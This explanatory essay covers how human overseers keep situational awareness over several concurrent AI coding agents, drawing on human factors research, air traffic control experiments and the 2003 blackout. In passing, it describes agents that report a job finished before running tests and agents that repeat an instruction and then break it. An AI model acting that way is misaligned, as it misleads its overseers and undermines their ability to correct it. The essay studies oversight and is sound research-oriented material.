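# Giving human overseers situational awareness over many concurrent AI agents

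## What situational awareness is and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools or acting in the world, without a person directing each step. Suppose a software developer has five agents working on an online shop. One is fixing a bug in the payment page, another is moving the customer records to a new database, a third is writing tests, a fourth is updating the outside code libraries the shop depends on, and the fifth is investigating why the search page is slow. These five agents are a fleet, which is the set of agents under one person or team at the same time. The developer is their overseer, the person responsible for noticing and correcting what they do wrong.

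Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, while machines do the task. Pilots flying on autopilot and operators of chemical plants and power grids were doing it long before AI agents existed. To do it well, the developer needs to know more than that five agents are running, or they cannot correct anything, but reading every line the agents write as it appears would leave no time for anything else. Human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines, calls the knowledge the developer needs situational awareness. *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) sums it up as "knowing what is going on". AI researchers also use the term for an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, but here it always refers to the human's awareness.

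### The three levels

The standard account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who published a definition in 1988 and a full model around it in 1995. She defines it as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting "their status in the near future". For a fighter pilot the volume is a region of sky, while for the developer it is the files, databases and services that the agents can change, over perhaps the next hour.

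Researchers number the parts as levels. Level 1, perception, is picking up the facts, such as that the database agent stopped four minutes ago and is waiting for a password. Level 2, comprehension, is understanding what the facts mean for one's goals. For example, the library agent may have just replaced the library that handles card payments while the agent on the payment bug is still repairing code written for the old version. Each agent's window shows only its own part of this, so the developer has to combine the two facts to notice the conflict. Level 3, projection, is predicting what will happen next. In about ten minutes, the test agent will run its tests against a half-moved customer database, and the tests will fail in ways that look like faults in the payment page. A developer who foresees this can delay the tests rather than risk losing an hour to a nonexistent bug.

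The higher levels build on the lower ones, but each can fail separately, and the remedies differ. A better alert might have helped if the developer never saw that the database agent had stopped. But if the developer saw both library messages and missed the conflict, another similar message would probably not have helped.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research for the US military, calls human awareness of AI systems critical for overseeing them. In the report, this awareness includes knowing the system's current and projected performance and what information the system has. The report also lists methods for improving that awareness as a research gap.

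### Mental models, attention and workload

People interpret new facts using mental models, which are knowledge, built up over time, of how a thing works and tends to behave. A mental model lasts for years, while awareness of a situation can become outdated in minutes. A developer who has used an agent for months may know that it often reports a job as finished before running the tests, and will interpret "finished" differently from a newcomer.

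Working memory holds only a few items, and novices have to keep the facts there while working out what they mean. In Endsley's model, experienced people get around this limit because they recognise a familiar pattern and quickly understand what is happening and what is likely to happen next. But if their mental model is wrong, they will misread the situation just as quickly. This risk is greater with AI agents than with a pump or a valve, because a new version of the underlying AI model may behave differently from the version the developer's expectations are based on.

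Attention is also limited. People direct some of it according to their goals, so a developer working on the payment bug looks at whatever relates to payments. Bright, loud or moving things draw some of it too, whether or not they matter. People need both kinds of attention, because a developer guided only by the payment bug would miss an unexpected failure in the search agent's window, while reacting only to flashing notices would keep interrupting their thinking.

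Workload is the demand that a task places on this limited attention and effort. It can vary separately from awareness. A developer with five quiet agents has a low workload but may not know what the agents have done in the past half hour, while another who is barely keeping up with questions from all five may know exactly where each one stands. The two do affect each other. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in a task with unmanned vehicles. Idleness also does harm, so making a job easier does not necessarily make a person better informed. For example, a single green tick for the whole fleet would reduce the developer's workload but also remove most of their awareness.

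### Freeze-probe tests

Researchers have devised at least 38 tools for measuring situational awareness, but for most of them there is little evidence that they measure it well. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the most evidence behind it. In this freeze-probe test, the experimenter stops the task, blanks the displays and asks the person about the situation.

The questions come from a goal-directed task analysis. Analysts begin with the person's overall goal, divide it into sub-goals, and identify the decisions each sub-goal requires. For each decision, they list what the person needs to know and sort these needs into the three levels before writing any questions. Because the analysis is based on the person's decisions and not on what the system records, it can reveal needs that no existing screen meets.

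Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, went through these steps for one operator with 20 simulated robots. The robots could find a target on their own by following the strength of a signal, but they had no knowledge of hazardous areas. The operator received messages about the hazards, marked them on a tablet map, and could swipe to push nearby robots in some direction. The analysis produced six groups of things to know:

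- where the target and the active robots were
- how the robots were moving
- how far the task had got in the time
- the state of the hazards
- which robots were lost
- which robots were trapped

From these the researchers wrote questions for the three levels, and they paused the task at intervals to put them to 31 participants.

For the developer, the same procedure might give something like this:

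| Level | Decision | Question during the freeze | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which agent should I look at now? | Which agents are waiting for you? | The agents' logs |
| 2 | Can both changes go ahead? | Which agents are changing code that another agent relies on? | A comparison of the changes by someone who knows the code |
| 3 | Can I go to a meeting? | Which agent will need you next? | What happens when the agents run on |

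The experimenter compares each answer with what was actually true and reports the share of correct answers for each question or level. A developer who answers 90% of level 1 questions correctly but only 40% of level 3 questions has a different problem from one with the opposite result, and an average would hide the difference. Some questions in the table are harder to score than others. The experimenter can check the level 1 answer against logs in a second, but two good programmers could disagree about what "relies on" means in the level 2 question.

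Endsley (1995), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, tested whether stopping the work changes it and found in two studies that the freezes were not intrusive. Two other doubts are harder to dismiss. Someone who has been through one round of questions can guess what the next will cover and start watching for those things. The test also partly measures memory, because the screens are blank during the questions. A developer who can't recall which agent is waiting, but could find out with a glance, gets the question wrong and may still do the job well.

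The method also requires pausing the task, which can't be done with live air traffic, so it is used mostly in simulators. Software agents are a partial exception because a developer can pause most of them mid-task, but the shop's customers and the developer's colleagues will carry on in the meantime.

### Self-ratings

A cheaper method is to ask people how aware they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, people rate ten things after the task, commonly on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Three of them concern the demand on attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four concern the supply: the person's arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. The last three concern understanding: the quantity of the information, its quality, and how familiar the situation was. With the ratings in each group added up, the score is

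SART = U − (D − S)

where U is understanding, D is demand and S is supply. The lowest possible score is −14 and the highest is 46.

A developer who rates understanding at 16, demand at 12 and supply at 18 gets a SART score of 16 − (12 − 18), or 22. If the agents change course more often the next day, and the developer raises the demand rating to 18 but leaves the other two unchanged, the score falls to 16. SART thus mixes workload into its measure of awareness, which makes it harder to study how one affects the other.

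A worse problem with self-ratings is that people cannot report what they have missed. If the database agent stopped at two o'clock and the developer did not notice, the afternoon would have felt calm. The developer would then rate demand as low, spare attention as high and the situation as clear, all of which raise the score. A freeze-probe question about which agents were waiting would have shown at once that the developer had missed the stopped agent.

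Self-ratings may still have some value. In the robot experiment, Wattearachchi and colleagues found that self-ratings correlated with freeze-probe results. A rating also hints at a person's confidence, which matters because people who feel sure they understand the situation do not check it. But a survey in which developers report that they feel they are keeping track of their agents mainly shows how they feel and is only weak evidence about the agents.

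### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who monitor an automated task instead of doing it tend to lose both awareness of it and the skill to do it, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Doing a task by hand maintains awareness without extra effort, because a person has to look at the state of things in order to act and then sees what the action did. Automation removes this need to look. Attention also wanders when little happens, the system often shows less of its workings than the person would have seen by doing the job, and people remember information less well when they merely receive it than when they have to use it. Researchers have tested this on air traffic controllers, among others.

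*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known explanation of why engineers keep running into the problem. It is about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate what they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both of these duties harder.

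Operators need manual skills to take over from automation, and those skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators also forget how the plant behaves unless they use that knowledge, and they learn little of it from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them manually, experience that later operators would not have.

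Even a skilled operator needs time to build up a mental picture of the process. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists more of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out from the readings than of the readings themselves. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once must act on very little information.

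Laboratory studies of vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is too late to correct. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check it as it works and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that judgement should be trusted here, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible.

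Some of this does not carry over to the developer. Coding has no counterpart to the plant operator's feel for timing. Stopping is also easier. Bainbridge advised that a process with a simple and inexpensive shutdown should shut down automatically, and a coding agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop safely, although stopping does not restore customer records it has already deleted. The developer does still have to build up a picture of the work slowly, and needs a separate picture for each of five agents. The problem of speed also carries over, and it is worse for the developer. Bainbridge had in mind computers that follow written rules. An agent built on a language model has no such list of rules, so the developer would have nothing to check its decisions against even with unlimited time.

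The National Academies committee largely accepts the point about speed. Its report describes a person "on the loop" who may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves, but who isn't expected to catch an error before it happens. This is a more modest job, and perhaps a feasible one, but it still requires enough awareness to know when to intervene.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* makes an argument and reports no new experiment, and the studies it cites have mixed results. People controlling a single loop did better by hand, but people in a cockpit simulator, a more complex setting, did better with an autopilot. Under autopilot, pilots reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think. Overseeing many agents is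 more like flying the simulated aircraft than controlling a single loop, so the paper is weak support for the view that people should go back to doing everything themselves.

### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers in the field doubt that "situational awareness" explains anything. Accident investigators may write that an operator missed a warning because of a loss of situational awareness, then cite the missed warning as evidence of that loss. This reasoning is circular, so the term adds nothing to the fact it was supposed to explain.

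Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made this kind of complaint more general. A folk model, in their sense, substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large notion into specifics that someone can measure. No result can refute it, and people readily apply it to situations it was never meant for. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to trust automation too much and stop checking, but they extended the criticism to situational awareness, workload and trust. They proposed that researchers focus less on states of mind, which they can only infer, and more on what people do. With the five agents, that would mean timing how long a stopped agent waits for an answer rather than assessing what the developer knew. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea of a solution that makes the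 problem bigger to their own profession's standard remedies, which are training, procedures, design and automation itself.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens responded in 2008 to the charge that situational awareness is a folk model. They pointed to many experiments on awareness, workload and trust, and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance. Awareness can also be checked against the facts, such as whether the database agent is waiting. They also rejected the claim that nothing could refute the concept. Evidence that measured awareness fails to predict performance would count against it.

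The reply to the charge of circularity seems right for freeze-probe tests, because the experimenter finds out what the person knows before any mistake occurs and without reference to one. The critics have a point about accident reports in which lost awareness is inferred from the accident itself.

Whether situational awareness predicts performance is less settled. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which it did. But that meta-analysis included only positive and statistically significant correlations, so it was bound to find that awareness predicts performance. An analysis without this filter found smaller average effects. Individual studies also show that one can improve without the other. Wattearachchi and colleagues found that awareness correlated with performance, yet their participants performed better from one attempt to the next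 while their awareness stayed about the same. They also describe a study of a new fighter aircraft that gave pilots better awareness without better mission results, partly because the pilots had not yet adapted their tactics. These findings suggest that awareness helps people who know how to use it, and that a good score on either measure should not be taken as evidence of a good score on the other.

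Critics also object to the concept on moral grounds. They point to a ship's officer whom a Canadian court convicted in 2013 after, by their account, the prosecution argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain situational awareness. Researchers had introduced the term to improve displays, but it had become a standard for blaming the people who use them. Overseers of AI agents could likewise be blamed for lacking an awareness that their tools never made possible.

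Other critics keep the concept but apply it to systems instead of individuals. Stanton and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, describe awareness as belonging to a whole system of people and tools. Paul Salmon, who has developed the idea with Stanton, treats it as emerging from how the parts work together. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to one of Dekker's attacks on the concept, concludes in its subtitle that systems, not people, lose situational awareness. If the developer overlooks the stopped database agent, a researcher of this school asks where in the system the fact was available and why it did not reach the person who had to act on it.

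Endsley replied in 2015 that criticisms of the three-level model rest on misunderstandings of it, and held that a display can contain information but cannot be aware of anything. Her definition of team awareness also focuses on individuals. Each member must have the awareness that their own responsibilities require, so it is not enough for a fact to be elsewhere in the team if the member who needs it does not have it.

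A freeze-probe test with blank screens would penalise the developer for remembering little, even if they look things up quickly, whereas on the distributed view the developer and the screen together may be doing fine. The distributed view better describes work with a fleet too large for anyone to hold in memory. It is weaker on responsibility, because an overseer deciding whether to stop an agent is not helped by information on a screen that nobody has opened.

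## Air traffic controllers who watch instead of control

An air traffic controller's screen shows nearly every fact the job requires, so air traffic control is a good setting for studying how much of a display the viewer takes in. It is also one of the few kinds of supervision in which researchers have compared people doing the work with the same people only watching it. In the 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected that automation, and pilots choosing their own routes, might leave controllers monitoring traffic instead of directing it, so it sponsored experiments on how this would affect their situational awareness.

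### How an en-route controller works

En-route controllers handle aircraft between airports, mostly at cruising altitude. Each controller or pair of controllers has a sector, a block of airspace with fixed borders. The radar display shows each aircraft as a position symbol with a data block beside it, a few characters of text giving the aircraft's call sign, altitude and speed. At the time of these experiments, controllers also had a rack of paper flight strips next to the display, one for each aircraft. Each strip showed the planned route, and controllers marked changes on it by hand.

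The pilot reads back each instruction, called a clearance, and the controller listens for mistakes. In a two-person team, the radar controller talks to the pilots while the data controller manages the flight strips and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. When an aircraft approaches the sector's border, the controller offers it to the next sector. The controller there accepts the handoff, and the pilot changes radio frequency.

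A controller's first duty is to keep aircraft apart. Under the US rules of the 1990s, two aircraft had to be at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (2,000 feet above an altitude of 29,000 feet). A controller who let two aircraft break both limits at once had made an operational error. To avoid such errors, controllers have to project where aircraft will be. Two airliners flying head-on at the same height, each at 480 knots, approach each other at 16 nautical miles a minute, so a pair 37 miles apart will break the 5-mile limit in two minutes.

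Controllers use "the picture" to mean their grasp of where the aircraft are, what each pilot has agreed to do, and which pairs will need attention soon. They rarely lose it badly enough to cause an operational error. In 1993 the en-route centres recorded 430 such errors while handling about 37 million aircraft, or one for every 86,000.

### What controllers remembered of a busy sector

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, studied what goes wrong in those rare cases. They showed 20 fully qualified controllers at the Atlanta centre re-creations of 14 real errors from 1993 and 1994, with recorded radar data played in step with the radio recordings. Four controllers saw each error, always in a part of the airspace they were certified to control.

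The controllers took a freeze-probe test, but on replays of someone else's work instead of their own. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the error and stopped twice, two minutes before the error and again as it happened. At each stop, the screen went blank and the controllers received a map of the sector with no aircraft on it. They marked every aircraft they knew of and answered questions about each one.

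On average, the controllers marked eight of about 13 aircraft. Most of the other scores below count only marked aircraft, so completely forgetting an aircraft does not lower those scores.

| What the controllers reported | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pairs that had lost or would lose separation | 86% |
| Letters of the call sign (such as the airline) | 74% or 80% (Endsley and Rodgers give both) |
| Whether the sector controlled the aircraft, or soon would | 74% |
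| The aircraft's presence | 67% |
| Climbing, descending or level | 66% |
| Leaving the sector within two minutes | 64% |
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 60% |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48% |
| Number in the call sign | 38% |
| Turning or flying straight | 35% |
| Speed, within 10 knots | 28% |
| Which aircraft had yet to complete a clearance | 23% |

The controllers also reported problems that did not exist. In 39% of cases they thought weather was affecting the traffic or soon would, although it affected none of the flights.

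Controllers recalled less as traffic increased. Endsley and Rodgers found that the share of aircraft controllers could report fell quickly beyond about eight to ten. Their knowledge of the aircraft they did recall also became less accurate. Heavier traffic was most strongly linked to failing to recall an aircraft at all, followed by errors about speed and about which aircraft were about to leave the sector. Knowledge of separation problems did not decline with traffic. The controllers seem to have kept track of these problems, which mattered most, at the expense of other information. Following up on clearances suffered most, probably because controllers had to turn to other aircraft once they had given a pilot an instruction.

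The controllers also rated the workload they would have felt if they had been controlling the traffic. These ratings explained only about 6% of the variation in the share of aircraft they reported, while the number of aircraft explained 33%. Perceived workload is therefore a poor guide to how much a person is missing.

The controllers were weaker at projection than the 86% for separation suggests. In ten of the 14 cases, two minutes before the error, none of the four controllers watching named the two aircraft involved. Some of those conflicts may have come from a clearance given in the last two minutes, which nobody could have foreseen. But in eight cases at least one of the four failed to identify the error even as it happened, and in five of these someone had left one of the two aircraft off the map. The controllers who had made the errors did no better. Investigators recorded whether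 the controller knew an error was occurring in 12 cases, and in eight of them the controller did not know.

Watching instead of controlling may have lowered the scores. Endsley and Rodgers compare their results with a 1991 simulation in which trainees controlled the traffic themselves. The trainees, who should have done worse than qualified controllers, got 82% of headings, 73% of altitudes and 53% of speeds right. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different traffic and procedures, and the Atlanta replays contained about 50% more aircraft than a normal sector there. A proper test would have the same people both watch and control traffic.

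### The same controllers in both roles

Willems and Truitt (1999) ran that test in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*. Their 16 controllers came from 12 US centres and worked an invented sector, so nobody already knew it. After four practice sessions, each controller worked four half-hour scenarios, controlling traffic as usual in two and monitoring it in the other two. One scenario of each kind was light, with a new aircraft about every two minutes, and the other was heavy, with one every minute. During monitoring, the aircraft avoided each other without help, handoffs happened automatically, and the controllers did not talk to pilots.

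The researchers left the screen on while they tested awareness. Someone telephoned the controller with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and timed the answer. Unlike a freeze-probe test, this method does not penalise controllers who look a fact up instead of remembering it. Half the questions were about the present and half about the future. At the end of each scenario, the controllers also had to put the data blocks back beside the right aircraft from memory.

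| | Controlling, light | Controlling, heavy | Monitoring, light | Monitoring, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to answer about the present | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Seconds to answer about the future | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Data blocks put back correctly | 64% | 43% | 52% | 37% |
| Workload, self-rated out of 10 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Overall awareness, self-rated out of 10 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

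When controllers monitored heavy traffic, they took twice as long to answer questions about the present as in any other condition. They also remembered fewer data blocks when monitoring than when controlling, at both levels of traffic. Yet on average, they rated their own awareness highest in the condition where they were slowest and remembered least. The differences between the ratings were small, and Willems and Truitt conclude only that the controllers perceived no change in their awareness. The controllers may have judged their awareness partly by how easy the work felt, since monitoring heavy traffic felt about half as demanding as controlling it.

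Each condition in the experiment had its own traffic scenario and questions, so the three questions about the present in the heavy monitoring scenario may simply have been harder. The statistical analysis also treated each controller's three answers as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The memory test, which did not depend on the wording of questions, also suggests that monitoring damages awareness. However, answers about the future showed no loss, so the evidence of damage is limited to awareness of the present situation and memory.

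Motivation is another possible explanation. The monitoring controllers had little reason to make plans, because they knew no pilot would carry them out. A supervisor who can intervene might stay better informed. But half an hour is much shorter than a working shift, and attention may get worse over longer periods.

A camera also tracked the controllers' eyes. Basic measures, such as the number of glances and blinks, did not differ reliably between controlling and monitoring, and the researchers contradict themselves on whether monitoring made glances longer. In heavy traffic, however, monitoring controllers looked from object to object on the radar display in a more predictable order than active controllers did. Willems and Truitt suspect that active controllers search for what their plans require, while monitors look wherever something happens on the screen. If so, a log of where people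 look could show that someone has watched the whole screen, but not whether they were looking for anything in particular.

Even active controllers lost some situational awareness in heavy traffic. They recalled far fewer data blocks than in light traffic, and expert observers rated their awareness and planning lower. They also issued more altitude changes per aircraft (1.9 compared with 1.4), which suggests that they were making corrections as they went because they had less time to plan.

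### Adding automation to a team

Some tools do part of the controller's job, which leaves the controller between full control and pure monitoring. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) tested another 16 controllers with three sets of equipment: paper flight strips, electronic strips that flagged conflicts, and a fuller tool that predicted conflicts and let controllers try out a solution before using it. Each controller worked in light and heavy traffic, as both radar controller and data controller.

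Awareness fell with more traffic and, overall, with more automation. It was also lower in the data controller's seat. However, Willems and Heiney also report that awareness was lower with the middle level of automation than with either none or the full tool. They attribute part of the problem to the data controller looking at the tool instead of the radar display, and so giving the radar controller less help. The benefits of planning ahead made up for this in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the radar controller needed that help, and the tool was at risk of going unused when there were the most conflicts to predict. Controllers also trusted the tool less in heavy traffic, although its calculations had not changed.

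Automation also raised workload, perhaps because the controllers were new to the tool. But when the expert observers saw a difference in performance, it favoured the more automated conditions. A team can therefore perform better with a tool while knowing less about the traffic. Whether the better performance justifies the lost awareness depends on how often the tool fails and how quickly the team must then take over.

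### Watching the present at the expense of the future

If controllers cannot keep track of everything, it matters what they do keep track of. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tested 12 instructors, all qualified controllers, in simulated traffic. They measured awareness with freeze-probe questions, timed questions with the screen on, self-ratings, and planted errors that the controllers had to notice. To measure performance, an expert watched each controller and marked them against a standard training form, then counted the actions still needed at the end of each scenario to get every aircraft safely out of the sector. A low count means that the controller had been working efficiently.

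Controllers who did better on freeze-probe questions about the future left fewer actions undone, while those who did better on questions about the present left more. The four controllers who did well on the present but poorly on the future left an average of 24 actions undone, compared with eight for the two who showed the opposite pattern. Controllers who rated their own understanding of the situation higher also tended to leave more undone. Durso and colleagues suggest that these controllers understood the present but, in doing so, neglected what came next.

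Groups of four and two people cannot establish this, especially with only three test questions of each kind. The two performance measures also barely agreed with each other, and the expert gave better marks to controllers who knew about either the present or the future. The results do not show that supervisors can stop looking at the present. In one of the scenarios with planted errors, controllers who caught more errors tended to have answered more questions about the present elsewhere in the experiment, although this link was also weak. An overseer of AI agents has to both keep work moving and catch mistakes, which may require different kinds of attention.

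The planted errors were kinds that often lead to real operational errors, such as a pilot reading back a clearance wrongly or not following it, or a colleague entering the wrong route into the computer. These experienced instructors noticed about half of them while actively controlling the traffic.

### Practices that keep the picture

The sector is air traffic control's oldest protection against overloading controllers' memory, because it limits how many aircraft one controller or team has to think about. Atlanta's sectors normally held about 8.4 aircraft, close to the point at which recall began to fall in the replays. The procedures for the invented sector required the radar controller to recognise when the sector was becoming too full and to act. But limiting numbers is not enough, since one of the 14 errors happened with two aircraft in the sector and another with three. The controller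 saw the first of these errors developing, from a difference in how fast the two aircraft were climbing or closing, but could not prevent it.

Traffic rules also reduce what a controller has to remember. In Willems and Truitt's invented but realistic sector, the airways were one-way. Aircraft going south or west flew at even-numbered altitudes, and those going north or east flew at odd ones. A controller could therefore infer much about an aircraft from its position. But people may keep relying on the usual pattern when an aircraft departs from it. Two of the Atlanta errors involved this, and in one the controller had expected an aircraft to descend faster than it did.

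Handoffs help controllers maintain their picture of the traffic at sector borders, because responsibility for each aircraft passes to a named person at a definite moment. The rules of the invented sector also required controllers to resolve any potential conflict before removing an aircraft's full data block from the screen. When one controller replaces another at the same desk, the outgoing controller gives a relief briefing. In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, the briefing covered the state of the equipment, the general pattern of traffic and any faulty navigation aids. Willems and Truitt allowed about 30 seconds for theirs. No pilots called during that time, and a second expert updated the flight strips. For the first five minutes, the incoming controllers glanced more often and more briefly than they did later. The researchers think the controllers were checking the briefing against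 the screen.

None of these experiments compared briefed controllers with unbriefed ones, but FAA records from the years before the Atlanta study offer some indirect evidence. Investigators linked 3% of operational errors to poor relief briefings, 15% to coordination, 36% to communication (including 20% in which someone made or missed a mistake in a readback), and 59% to problems using the radar display. An error could have more than one cause, and the figures do not show how many errors the briefings prevented.

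Controllers also learn to scan the display systematically so that no aircraft goes unexamined for long. However, an orderly scan does not prove awareness. In the eye-tracking results for heavy traffic, the monitors had the more orderly scan but the worse scores. Conflict alerts have a clearer purpose, because a computer can project two flight paths more reliably than a busy person can. The Atlanta controllers were much worse at naming a conflict two minutes ahead than at recognising one on the screen, so an alert is most useful if it comes early.

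The remaining idea is to give the monitoring controller something to do. Endsley and Rodgers recommended designs that keep controllers making decisions. But keeping people busy is not enough, since several studies in the 1990s found that removing much of the work with flight strips did not harm controllers' thinking and could free time for the traffic. *Situation Awareness Prompts*, by Kim, Borst and Mulder at Delft University of Technology, proposes a window beside the radar display that shows a supervising controller yes-or-no questions about the traffic. A bar counts down the time left to answer, and the window keeps a score of right and wrong answers. The questions would make the controller look for particular facts, and the score would reveal a loss of awareness that the controller might not feel, judging by the FAA experiment. But the questions would also take up attention, so they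 could do harm in heavy traffic.

### What carries over to AI agents

Aircraft are unusually easy to keep track of. Endsley and Rodgers could ask the same dozen questions about every aircraft and check most of the answers against computer data. The five agents working on the online shop have much less in common. A display could show whether each is running, waiting or finished, but the developer most needs to know something different about each one. For the database agent, it is whether the old customer records are still intact, and for the agent studying the slow search page, it is which explanations the agent has ruled out.

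Most of an agent's work can be followed only by reading text. The controllers in the eye-tracking experiment looked at an aircraft or its data block for about half a second at a time, while a 200-word progress report takes most people nearly a minute to read. The figure of eight to ten aircraft therefore can't be used to estimate how many agents a person can oversee. But people with too many agents to follow will probably still lose track of some entirely, as controllers do with aircraft, rather than just know a little less about each.

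Projection is harder with agents than with aircraft because physics does not constrain their progress in the same way. An airliner's position a minute from now is nearly certain, but a coding agent that has finished four of its five steps may complete the last in ten seconds or spend an hour on it without making progress. However, most agents can pause, so a developer who cannot tell whether two of them are about to interfere with each other can stop one and check.

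Conflict alerts work for aircraft because a computer can measure the distance between them. The nearest equivalent for the shop would be a warning that two agents are changing the same file. That would catch some collisions but miss the one over the payment library, because the two agents involved may never touch the same file. Sectors are also harder to apply to agents, since aircraft in different sectors can only come close to each other near a border, while agents at opposite ends of a project can interfere through a shared database. If several people share oversight of a fleet of agents, they should divide it according to what the agents can change. Giving each person an equal number of agents would be simpler, but it could leave two conflicting agents with different overseers.

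Of the controllers' weaknesses, difficulty following up on instructions is the most likely to reappear when people oversee AI agents. The Atlanta controllers seldom knew which aircraft had yet to complete a clearance. A developer who tells the database agent to leave the live records alone and then turns to the payment bug is in much the same position. A readback catches a pilot's mishearing but helps less with an agent, which can repeat an instruction perfectly and still break it ten steps later, so the developer needs a check on what the agent does.

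People who oversee agents may well fail to notice their own loss of awareness too, since nothing about that failure is specific to aircraft. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the evidence comes from 16 controllers who had almost nothing to do, whereas a developer still gives instructions and makes decisions. But a developer considering a sixth agent will probably decide by how well they feel they are keeping up with five, and the controllers' experience suggests that this feeling is unreliable. It would be safer for the developer to write down from memory which agents are waiting and what each of the others is changing, and then check whether they were right.

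## The 2003 blackout and the operators whose alarms had stopped

The air traffic controllers in those experiments lost track of aircraft while their displays were working. On 14 August 2003, the operators of an electricity grid in northern Ohio worked for almost an hour and a half without realising that their alarm system had stopped. The blackout that followed affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is unusually good evidence of what the operators believed at the time, because the investigators had transcripts of the operators' phone calls.

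### What a grid control room monitors

Power companies cannot cheaply store electricity in bulk, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment. Operators also have little control over which lines the power takes. It divides among all the available lines, and when one disconnects, the others immediately pick up its load. A line carrying more current gets hotter, stretches and sags. If it touches a tree, protective equipment disconnects it, which is called a trip. The line may then reconnect automatically or stay out of service.

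The industry's main safety rule requires operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any one line or generator, even the most important one. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to get the grid back to a state where it could survive another. Operators therefore need to know both what is happening now and what would happen if something else failed.

Equipment at power stations and substations sends readings to the control room, typically every few seconds. An alarm processor compares these readings with set limits and checks whether any switches have opened or closed. When it detects a problem, it sounds a tone, changes a symbol on the screen and adds a line to a log. Nobody could watch all the readings, so operators rely on alarms to know where to look.

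Another program, the state estimator, combines the available measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate the voltages and flows throughout it. If the model treats a tripped line as still in service, the measurements will not fit and the program may find no solution. Contingency analysis starts from a good estimate and calculates what would happen if each line or generator failed. In Endsley's terms, alarms mainly support level 1, the state estimator supports level 2 and contingency analysis supports level 3.

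FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was its reliability coordinator, an organisation that watches a wider region and helps manage emergencies. MISO covered 37 grids across more than a million square miles. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the grid to the south and had a different coordinator, PJM.

### 14 August by the clock

MISO's tools failed first. At about 12:15, its state estimator produced a result with too large an error because its model treated an out-of-service line as in service. To look for the fault, an analyst switched off the estimator's automatic run, which normally happened every five minutes. The analyst had fixed the fault by about 13:00 but forgot to switch the automatic run back on before going to lunch.

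At 13:31, Eastlake 5, a large generator near Cleveland, shut down, and FirstEnergy had to import more power over its lines. FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis, but nobody consulted it that afternoon.

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running the software failed. The system automatically moved its programs, including the stalled alarm software, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent an automatic page to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their checks showed all the expected programs running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again.

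At about 14:40, MISO's staff noticed that their state estimator was not running. By then a line in southern Ohio had tripped, and the model was wrong again. An engineer suspected that line, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service, and nobody checked with PJM until about 15:29. The tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04.

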